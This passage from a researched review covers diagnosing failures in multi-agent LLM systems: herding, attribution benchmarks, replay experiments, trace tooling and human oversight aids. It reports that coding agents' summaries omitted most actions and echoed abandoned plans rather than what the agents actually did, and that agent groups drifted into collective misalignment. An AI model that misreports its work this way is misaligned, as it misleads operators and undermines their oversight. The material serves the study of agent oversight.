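Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations when agents can see the counts, and q(i) is its share when they can't. If two songs would get half each without the counts but get 90% and 10% with them, D is about 0.37. On average, divergence among the models was about nine times that among people with randomly ordered lists, and about four times with sorted ones. People's choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds, but the models' choices didn't do so consistently.

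The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists, so today's strongest models may herd less than the average of these 13. But Hashemi and colleagues found that herding less did not guarantee that a population would correct itself. In every population they tested, the agents all used the same model and did not talk to each other.

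Groups can also acquire preferences that their members lack. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of two words. Some groups adopted the word their members had individually disfavoured, and others developed a strong preference although their members were initially neutral. Groups of Llama agents converged on one word almost every time, whereas groups of GPT agents showed only mild effects.

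Critics of earlier experiments of this kind argued that the results look no different from "data leakage", where models repeat what they learned in training. They also called it trivial that an agent sticks to a word that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that an agent's next partner is usually a different agent, so sticking to a word can make it harder for the group to agree. This addresses the charge of triviality but doesn't rule out that training shapes how the agents play.

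### Hard to predict is not the same as unexplained

People often call such effects "emergent", which can mean either that nobody could easily have predicted the behaviour by studying the agents, or that even full knowledge of the agents and their interactions would not explain it. The song experiment is good evidence that such effects are hard to predict, but it gives no reason to think that the listeners' choices and interactions couldn't explain the results. Each world's hits depended on which songs happened to get early recommendations, and a full record of the choices would show how those leads grew.

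In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) show how far knowledge of single agents can explain collective behaviour. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each running on a small open model, mistral:7b. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. Separately, they asked single agents whether they would share the post if m of their k contacts had done so, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of m and k. They call the fraction of yes answers f(m, k).

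An agent gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if an agent with three contacts shares a post with probability 0.1 after one of them does, 0.3 after two and 0.6 after all three, the probability that it has shared by the end is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%. Using these probabilities and the shape of the network, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts would spread, including sudden jumps. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached 73% of agents when about 1.6% had shared it at the start.

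The predictions failed when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, but one that saw 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts hid this difference, and predictions made that way missed the gun-rights cascade on the sparse network. Testing an agent in isolation, or in one large group, would therefore have misled an operator about how a network of agents would behave.

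Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected the predictions to succeed, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. An agent with a long context and a memory file responds to far more than that, and nobody could measure its response to every combination, so the behaviour of a group of such agents may stay unpredictable in practice. To show that this behaviour was also inexplicable, researchers would need to find two systems that had the same agents, starting conditions, interactions and random choices but behaved differently as wholes. None of these experiments found such a pair.

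Zhu and colleagues claim that the behaviour of such systems cannot be reduced to the sum of explanations of their components. This is true if each component is explained separately, because separate explanations of the AWS outage would leave out the order of events at the DNS record. But AWS explained the outage by describing the components and how they interacted, so the claim would be wrong if it also covered explanations that include interactions.

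A complete account of every interaction can still be useless to a person, who would learn little from a list of 720 agents' song choices. The description "this song got an early lead, and later agents followed the count" is shorter, and it would remain true if many of the individual choices had been different. Dennett made the same point with the stockbroker's order. Descriptions of the whole system are therefore worth having even when the parts and their interactions would explain everything in principle.

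Zhu and colleagues argue that auditing each component cannot establish that a whole system is safe, and that regulators should require evidence about how agents coordinate and how decisions lead to one another over time. They would judge explanations by whether people can use them to predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Their proposal is untested, but the AWS outage supports their argument. A clean-up program that deletes only old plans, as designed, could pass an audit, and so could an Enactor that checks its plan before starting. An audit would find the fault only if somebody was responsible for checking how the two programs could affect the same record.

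## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, so that someone can decide which agent to change and where. The answer depends on how "responsible" is defined as well as on what the log shows, and the usual definition leaves much unspecified.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define responsibility by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, pick a step t at which an agent made a mistake, and replace that mistake with a correct action. Everything before t stays the same, and the later actions change as needed to be correct. The mistake is a "decisive error" if:

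Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition uses the earliest one, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

In the double refund, at least three corrections would have saved the shop £80.

| Time | Agent | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Payment agent | Attach a reference number to the payment, so that the bank rejects any repeat (a safe retry) |
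| 35 | Checking agent | Refresh the ledger copy before reading it |
| 36 | Planning agent | Wait, or ask the bank, before ordering another payment |

The payment agent is responsible under the definition, because its step at second 3 came first. But the definition covers only mistakes, and it's not clear that the payment agent made one. If its payment tool had no field for a reference number, the fault lay with whoever built the tool, and the next candidate is the checking agent. If the checking agent was instructed to read the ledger copy, it did its job, and only the planning agent is left. So which agent is responsible depends on what each agent was supposed to do, which the log may not show.

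Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, a 2026 paper on learning from successful runs, removed 12 of 100 failed runs from its test set because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. Wang and colleagues note that failures caused by how the work was divided often can't be traced to a single faulty agent. The definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, which was not true of the programs that collided in the AWS outage.

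Letting all the later actions become correct also has an odd result. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 2, corrects itself at step 4 and makes a fatal mistake at step 10. Correcting step 2 and everything after it gives a successful run, so a literal reading would identify step 2 as the cause, even though that mistake was harmless. Annotators have to use their judgement to avoid this. The instructions for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, separate mistakes that the agent later repaired from the one that caused the failure.

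### Who&When and TRAIL

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether language models can find the agent and the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

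The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The results are averages over the two types of system in the dataset, and over runs in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
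|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best score for identifying the agent is well above chance, but the best for identifying the step is barely above it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the easier measure because one agent may act many times in a run. If the planning agent caused the failure, a judge can pick the wrong one of its decisions and still get credit for naming the right agent. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

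The methods did better in aggregate. For the one system with enough failures to count, all three identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often. An operator could use this result to decide which agent to work on next, even if the methods are poor at judging individual failures.

Annotators also agree less as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators labelled each of 486 failures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. A model's score on the coding runs therefore partly measures how well it matches the majority label on failures that the annotators disagreed about.

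TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, uses structured traces to locate problems, whereas the task in Who&When is to identify one decisive agent and step. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 118 traces, apparently from TRAIL, as its second test set. These traces averaged about eight spans, which makes them much shorter than the runs on which Who&When's judges did worst.

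### Higher scores in 2026

Scores have risen since. The same 2025 method, which infers causes from logs, identified the correct step 36.2% of the time, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *DeFA* (October 2026) reran the one-step-at-a-time approach on Who&When with three models, which identified the correct step 22% to 27% of the time and the correct agent 41% to 47% of the time. About 60% of the answers were within three steps of the labeled step, which may be close enough for a person to find the mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent.

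The highest scores come from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, and they are misleading. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known cause. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of them, all from an agent playing text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of these runs. Small models trained on the dataset's labels found it in at least 99.7%.

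However, a simple program that scored the words of each step separately found every error. In all but one of the runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning was nearly always the one with the error. The trained models had learned where the reasoning stopped, and they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps. The untrained models lost at most 9.

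Errors that agents make on their own, the only kind an operator faces, are harder to spot from wording than inserted errors. On another dataset that Xu and Gao checked, a word-scoring program got 66% on inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural errors, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1.

Labels can be easy to guess for other reasons too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail customer-service runs. In many of those failures, the agent left out a required action, and the labels marked the step where it gave up. Model judges tended to name an earlier step as the root cause. Telling one judge to name the step where the agent gave up raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs, so most of its apparent errors there came from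 using a different definition of the decisive step.

### Kinds of failure and what goes with them

A developer can also ask what kind of failure keeps happening, instead of which step caused it. The best-known catalogue of failures is MAST, from 2025. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that MAST's 14 kinds of failure were derived from 150 traces, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says MAST covers more than 1,600. The kinds fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate checks. The double refund would go in the third group, since the check used old data.

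Finding 40 inadequate checks among 50 failures would give a team a good idea of where to start, but it wouldn't show that those checks caused the failures. In the MAST research, failures of checking were also common in successful runs.

The same problem affects *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of explaining AI systems. The first, feature attribution, scores the parts of an input, as SHAP does. For a program that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT, the scores ranked words fairly consistently when the researchers varied the input slightly (a correlation of 0.86). The second, trace-based diagnosis, was used for agents. GPT-5 read the full trace of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem, such as using a tool wrongly or losing track of the situation.

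In 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent tracking of the situation in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. Flagged runs succeeded 37.5% of the time, and unflagged runs 73.5%. The abstract overstates this result by saying that inconsistency reduces the chance of success by 49%, since the paper's discussion describes its conclusions as primarily correlational. Difficult requests may cause both the inconsistent tracking and the failures, in which case better tracking might not help much.

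The result is also fragile. It was the strongest of six comparisons. The percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 and 28 elsewhere. On a second benchmark, which used web-based tasks, the flag was about as common in successes as in failures, but there were only two successes.

The study also didn't compare the two methods directly. Chaduvula and colleagues applied feature attribution to the airline runs only to rank the six flags by how well they predicted success overall, which can't identify what went wrong in a particular run. The trace diagnoses are more specific, but nobody checked them against known causes. To test whether losing track of the situation caused a failure, someone would have to correct the agent's understanding mid-run and see what happened next.

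### Replaying a run with one step changed

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this kind of experiment on each step. The software keeps everything before the step, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to measure how often the run still fails.

Suppose the planning agent, given the same "no refund" message, would order another payment 70% of the time. Redoing its decision at second 36 then cuts the failure rate from 100% to 70%. Redoing the payment agent's first call also cuts it to 70%, even if that call is identical every time, because the planning agent gets to choose again later. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh choice still makes a clear difference, which here is the planning agent's decision at second 36. The decisive-error definition also relies on what would have happened otherwise, but it starts from the earliest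 step and could pick the payment agent at second 3.

When a failure needs two bad steps together, fixing either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the blame between steps using Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP. In a test with a known answer, the two steps that caused the failure received 0.44 and 0.45, and the step that didn't received about zero. These tests used small artificial models of a run, not real agents.

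Redrawing the agent's choice also cannot show that a step caused the failure if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the planning agent always ordered a second payment, every rerun would still fail, so the experimenter would have to supply a different action.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do exactly that, and their October 2026 benchmark is the most useful test of current models here. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, with refunds, cancellations, emails and stock. They collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which small models failed repeatedly. Each of 13 models, including two that had produced some of the failures, read every failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The original agent then carried on from there five times. As a control, it also carried on five times from the same step with its original action. The score is:

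causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Restarting from a randomly chosen step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time, so a test without this control would credit a useless diagnosis with those successes. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. There were five failures, out of 62, that no model could repair with a single action.

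In one run, the agent issued its refunds but sent the customer an inadequate email. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of an earlier refund instead. The agent then failed in all five runs, although it had succeeded in three of the five control runs.

This scoring accepts more than one answer. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount counts as a valid repair. This helps an operator who wants to know what would fix the failure, but it doesn't establish where the failure began. The results also come from one simulated business, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

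Diagnosing a failure afterwards and preventing it are different skills. Four of the models also watched the failing runs live, without being told how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points, while the other three scored about the same as before.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection deliberately breaks part of a working system, whereas replay starts from a failure and looks for a repair. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) combines fault injection with OpenTelemetry traces. The paper's software can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out, or return a garbled model reply. It marks the affected span so a developer can compare the faulty trace with a normal one.

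In one experiment, 30 programming tasks were run five times under each condition, and some conditions added a one-second delay. In a simple two-agent system, delaying one message made the run about 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team of software-writing agents, the same delay added an average of 59 seconds, and delaying a model call by one second added 48 seconds.

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute this to the delay cascading through later steps. It would be an odd cascade, though.

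A one-second pause gives the agents nothing new to react to unless something times out. The medians were much lower, at 6.6 and 13.9 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the averages. Language-model agents take different amounts of time on each run, and this variation may account for much of the difference.

Fault injection can show that a suspected cause can produce a failure. The shop could drop the bank's confirmation in a test system and count how often a second refund follows. If one follows in 80 of 100 runs, the weakness is real and worth fixing, even if it didn't cause this customer's double refund. To show that it did, the operator would still need the records of the run that handled the customer's refund.

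### Asking a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that explains why an agent acted as it did, whether or not anything failed. A language model chooses which experiments to run. It can have a simulator remove an agent, add one, make an agent act differently, or report what an agent was doing at a given time. After each result, the model drafts an explanation and queries the simulator again, for up to ten rounds.

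In one AXIS driving scenario, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. Another car had cut in front of it and slowed down to turn. When AXIS simulated the first car staying in its lane, that car lost speed, which suggested it had changed lanes because of the other car. A language model given the same scene but no simulator gave a vaguer and partly wrong answer, that the other car had moved ahead and created space.

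Across ten scenarios and five models, AXIS raised ratings of correctness by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Its explanations also made a car's goal easier to predict with four of the five models, but predictions of the car's next action improved with two models and got worse with three. The ratings and predictions came from another language model, not from people. Gyevnár and colleagues used the best-scoring round from each AXIS session but gave the comparison only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several tries.

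AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or a car was hidden from view. The models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tried an experiment in which one wasn't. For an operator, the equivalent would be a model that never tests what happens if the bank pays but fails to confirm.

### Randomness, cost and side effects

Rerunning a real agent is harder than rerunning a simulated one. Shah points out that companies that host language models can't guarantee the same output twice, even at the settings meant to remove randomness. A single successful rerun therefore proves little. If a run fails in three of five reruns, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. With 60 failures in 100 reruns, the range narrows to 50% to 69%.

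The restored starting point may be wrong as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, so the researchers want anyone who uses replay to report how often an unchanged replay matches the live run.

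Testing every step of a 66-step run, with five continuations and five controls per step, would take 660 partial runs. Canale and Soulis cut this to ten by asking a model to pick one suspicious step first, but the result then depends on the model's guess. Developers may also have to build a way to save and restore an agent's state, which took considerable work in *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method that tests suspected causes by intervening. When the later steps can't be rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a model to predict their results, which uses fewer resources but doesn't test what would actually happen.

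Actions with real consequences are the hardest to repeat. The shop can't pay a customer £80 every time it reruns its agents, and Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. A test would need a simulated bank that accepts the first payment and then loses the confirmation. If the simulated bank always confirmed payments, the double refund would never happen in the test, and every proposed fix would appear to work.

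## Combining both kinds of record for operators

The trace of the double refund shows a second payment of £80, but not why the planning agent ordered it. The agent's own record gives the reason, a belief that no refund had gone out, without showing that the belief was false. Developers can join the two records by writing the agent's goal and belief onto the span for the resulting action.

### The second payment with its reasons attached

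Span I in the refund trace covers the second call to the bank. Suppose the shop's developers add four attributes to it.

| Attribute | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal served | Get £80 to the customer for this refund | The planning agent's harness, from the task |
| Belief relied on | "Not refunded" | The planning agent, which must fill in this field to order a payment |
| Source of the belief | Span F, the reading of the ledger copy | The checking agent's harness, which sends the span's ID with its answer |
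| Age of the source | 35 seconds when read | The job that refreshes the copy, which saves the time in it |

The planning agent's harness passes these values to the payment agent along with the order, as it already does with the trace ID.

With both records combined, the operator can see that the second payment relied on an outdated copy of the ledger. The copy was 35 seconds old when the checking agent read it, and the first call to the bank had begun 32 seconds before that reading. The copy therefore predated the first payment and couldn't have listed it. Neither record could show this alone, because the trace didn't link the reading to the second payment and the agents' beliefs were recorded without their ages.

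A program could make the same comparison before sending any money, and block a repeat payment if the evidence for "not refunded" is older than the previous attempt. This would have stopped the second £80 payment. It could still miss a repeat if the bank paid just after a refresh. The operator could also search past refunds for the same fault.

The new attributes don't explain why the bank's confirmation got lost, and the operator still needs the bank's records to see that the customer has £160. If the planning agent runs on a language model, the belief field is just more text the model writes. Only reruns with a different message from the checking agent could test whether that belief led to the payment. For a BDI agent, the software can copy the belief from the context of the selected plan.

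*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes software that partly combines the two kinds of record. It extracts marked reasoning, plans and reflections from a model's replies and stores them as spans in the same trace as the agent's database and web calls. An operator could then read "The ledger shows no refund, so I will order the payment again" beside the record of the payment. The shared trace shows that the two belong to the same stretch of work, but not that the payment depended on that sentence. The paper reports no tests of the software.

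Steinder and Franke point out that OpenTelemetry's spans don't record how fresh an agent's memory was, and describe an out-of-date record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose recording everything an agent retrieves, along with the version of any program that summarised it, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent could have known. This is less ambitious than recording beliefs but more achievable, because the harness can do it without querying the model. It also avoids the guesswork AgentSight needs to match replies with their effects from outside.

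### Designs that keep goals while the system runs

Attaching goals to spans helps explain actions afterwards. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes comparing goals before anyone acts on them. In a factory, engineers turn people's goals into machine settings, and the reasons for those settings are lost. Machines may then keep working on a cancelled order, or two controllers may pursue incompatible goals until something fails.

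The Intention Abstraction Layer keeps every agent's intentions in a shared store. Each intention has a goal, a general strategy, constraints and the situation in which it applies. A language model translates plain sentences into this format using a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code compares each new intention with the active ones.

Markaj and colleagues tested the layer on one simulated conflict. A production scheduler planned to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would use about 92% of peak electrical load, but an energy manager aimed to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. The layer flagged the conflict before the batch ran and suggested starting at 17:00 or reducing the batch's demand.

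The parts evidently work together, but a single rule comparing demand with the cap would also have found this conflict. The test is therefore weak evidence for the paper's larger claim that the layer can detect conflicts without rules written in advance. The function that would help operators most would infer an intention from what the machines do and compare it with the declared one, but nobody has built it yet. The layer would also have missed the double refund, because both payments served the same intention.

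Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces*, propose an architecture called NOVAE, in which a single log serves for checking agents, explaining them and training them. The log has the form:

⟨starting event, [(state 0, changer 0), (state 1, changer 1), …], final state⟩

A "changer" is anything that changes the system's state, such as an action or a new belief. For the planning agent, one pair might be the state "the checking agent reported no refund" and the changer "order a payment". A program that checks rules needs only the changers, but an explainer also needs the states because they contain the beliefs behind each choice. A learning program receives states and returns the next changer.

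Ancona and colleagues have built a logger for Jason that records an agent's beliefs, plans, perceptions and choices in each reasoning cycle. They have also built a prototype in which a BDI agent learns to find its way around an office, using a stored map to rule out impossible moves. The log can include the learning program's estimated value for each possible move. An explainer could then answer "why not the other door?" with "its estimated value was lower", which is accurate but not very informative.

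These pieces and the explainer, AgentSpeaX, don't yet run as one system. The log also leaves out changes to the environment. A log of only the planning agent could be used to explain the second order, but it would not include the bank's two payments.

Self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as conditions change, has a longer history of keeping goals at runtime. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) lists work on goal models for running systems from 2010 and on self-explanation from 2012. *A Reference Architecture and Modelling Principles for Architectural Stability based on Self-Awareness* (2019) describes such software as maintaining a model of its requirements while it runs and explaining each adaptation by the requirements it serves. For the shop, the model might include "the customer has received exactly £80", a goal that none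 of the three agents was tracking. A monitor with access to the bank's records would mark this goal as met at second 5 and broken at second 38.

According to the same paper, researchers have used goal models at runtime in adaptive and context-aware systems. The stated aim of self-explanation is to help developers understand adaptations and give other people confidence in them. Keeping the model accurate is also difficult. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) notes that a model used for explanations may need changing whenever the software adapts, learns or receives an update, but leaves how to change it to future work. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still lists a model among the requirements for software that explains itself.

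### Turning a log into a readable account

A trace of several hundred spans is hard to read even with goals and beliefs attached. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's log into a structured report, then turn the report into prose.

A language model first divides the user's goal into small requirements. At each step, the report answers three yes-or-no questions about each requirement:

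- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does anything the agent wrote support that?
- Does anything a tool or the environment returned support it?

Every "yes" must point to an entry in the log. The language model proposes the answers, and ordinary code rejects any with a missing or unsuitable pointer. The code then labels each combination of answers. If the agent treats a requirement as settled without any evidence, the code labels it "ungrounded". If there is evidence but the agent acts as though there were none, the code marks the evidence as missed. Finally, a language model writes the narrative from the report, without seeing the raw log.

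In the double refund, one requirement might be to confirm that the customer has not already been paid. The planning agent treats this as settled at second 36, and the message "no refund" supports it, so the report would label the requirement "externally grounded" and flag no problem. The operator could use the report to go straight to the message, but the code would find the fault only if it checked how old the evidence was.

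The researchers used 548 logs from agents that answer questions with tools. They compared their method with two simpler ones that used the same language model. One filled in the whole report in a single step, and the other explained the raw log directly. For 32 runs, covering 12 questions, a human annotator also wrote a reference report from the log. The full method's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% for the single-step reports. The scoring was strict, since one wrong pointer made a whole entry wrong. The reference reports used the researchers' own format.

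People then rated the narratives for these runs.

| How the narrative was made | At least partly faithful to the log | Good overall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (32 narratives) | 100% | 97% |
| From a report written in one go (31) | 87% | 55% |
| Directly from the raw log (26) | 54% | 31% |

The direct explanations are the most worrying because nearly half misrepresented the run, yet raters considered 73% of them reasonably complete. Of 23 direct explanations, a second language model acting as a judge approved of 83% overall, while people approved of 22%. The model did much better when it could compare a narrative with the full method's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful. The structured report is therefore useful for checking narratives as well as for writing them.

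The direct method also produced no explanation for 99 of the 548 runs, even after 20 attempts each, while the full method produced one for every run. Some logs exceeded the limit of the researchers' free service plan, so a paid plan might narrow this gap. The researchers tested a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might also explain raw logs better. The raters judged the quality of the explanations but did not have to use them to diagnose a fault.

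### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many people who use coding agents rely on the summary the agent writes at the end of a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action in it.

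Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, and the method exaggerates the omissions because it matches each claim to at most one action. "I updated the tests" counts as one action even if the agent edited ten files. More troublingly, summaries of sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the others. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than its actions. An operator who reads only the summary is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has changed course.

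### Whether these aids help people find faults

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises the logs of a team of agents into three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it and the detailed operations. Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with this tool and another with a plain chronological log. With the layers, they reported an average of 3.67 faults and rated their confidence at 4.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.25 faults and a rating of 3.42 with the plain log.

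But the researchers had no list of the true faults, so some of the extra ones may have been wrong. The developers also agreed more when using the tool. With it, 58% of the faults reported in a run were reported by all three people who examined that run, compared with 20% with the plain log. The tool may have helped them find the real faults, or its summary may have steered them all to the same places.

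Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, did have correct answers to compare with. They tested a new display for an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The display sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. Among people who missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one. This increase in confidence was the largest effect, at 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for speed and 0.18 for accuracy.

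People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket contained two. An operator could make the same mistake with the double refund, because paying, checking and paying again is reasonable if the check is sound.

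The best evidence that a report can improve later work comes from *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave professional engineers a report on an agent's failures and 90 minutes to improve the agent, which at first passed 27% of a set of spreadsheet tasks. Six engineers with a report from the researchers' tool raised the pass rate to 57% on average, and six with a report from a simpler set of AI agents raised it to 43%. No group worked without a report, so the study can't show how much either report helped. On a harder set of tasks, the two groups' agents scored within about two percentage points of each other and of the unmodified agent.

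Twelve experts rated the individual findings in the two spreadsheet reports almost equally, with averages of 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Ratings of how good a finding looks may therefore be a poor guide to how useful the report is. This is also a reason to be cautious about the ratings of Vineis and colleagues' narratives.

### Misplaced trust in a fluent account

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people kept trusting flawed reasoning when they agreed with the model's answer, and that missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. An account of the double refund that left out the age of the ledger copy would be missing such a step.

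Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well themselves, where they were least able to check the work. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), seeing a failure makes people more careful, but the effect seems to wear off quickly.

Citing evidence helps only if the evidence is right. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) tested a language-model tool that looks for the causes of faults in server systems. For one network fault, it named the right cause but cited the wrong log lines in all five runs. An engineer who followed the citations would have looked in the wrong place, and a score based only on naming the right cause would not have shown the problem.

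A tool also needs a way to report that nothing is wrong. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's test of its own product, a coding agent without the product was asked to find the cause of an incident that had never happened, and it blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. To guard against such false explanations, the diagnostic program in *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of the evidence, competing hypotheses, contradictions and remaining checks. For the double refund, it could keep both "the bank never paid" and "the bank paid but the confirmation got lost" on the list until someone asked the bank.

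### When there are too many runs to read

An operator with 100,000 runs a day has to choose which ones to read. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which had 6,864 runs, shows one way to choose. For each combination of model and harness, it selected 20 fully successful runs and 60 others, spread across score ranges and types of task. It also added successful runs of the same tasks by the same models in a different harness, so a reader can compare a failure with a success.

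They recorded each run's chance of selection, which matters for estimating how common a problem is. Suppose the shop reads 50 of 100 failed refunds and 50 of 9,900 successful ones, and finds an old ledger reading in ten of the failures and one of the successes. The problem appears in 11% of the runs it read, but each failure it read represents two runs and each success represents 198, so the estimate for all 10,000 refunds is 218, or about 2%. This estimate is very uncertain because a single successful run accounts for 198 of the 218.

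Grouping similar runs further reduces how much operators have to read. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) merges many logs into one diagram of recurring steps, then groups the agents' outputs by the similarity of their text. In an example about access permissions, 98 answers formed one group of 58, another of 37 and three groups of one. A language model named each group from a sample of three runs, and the researchers treated the three single answers as negligible. Ignoring rare answers is fine for learning what agents usually do, but an operator may care most about the rare cases. Double refunds might not even appear as separate groups, because the agent's final message would probably match that of a normal refund.

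*Taxi* (2026) combines grouping with a database, so operators can also search for exact text or have a model sort runs into categories. Manglik and colleagues' tool goes further, with some agents suggesting patterns from a sample of runs and others testing each pattern against every run. On a set of difficult exam questions, it found that in 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code had run without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly, so ordinary error monitoring would have missed them.

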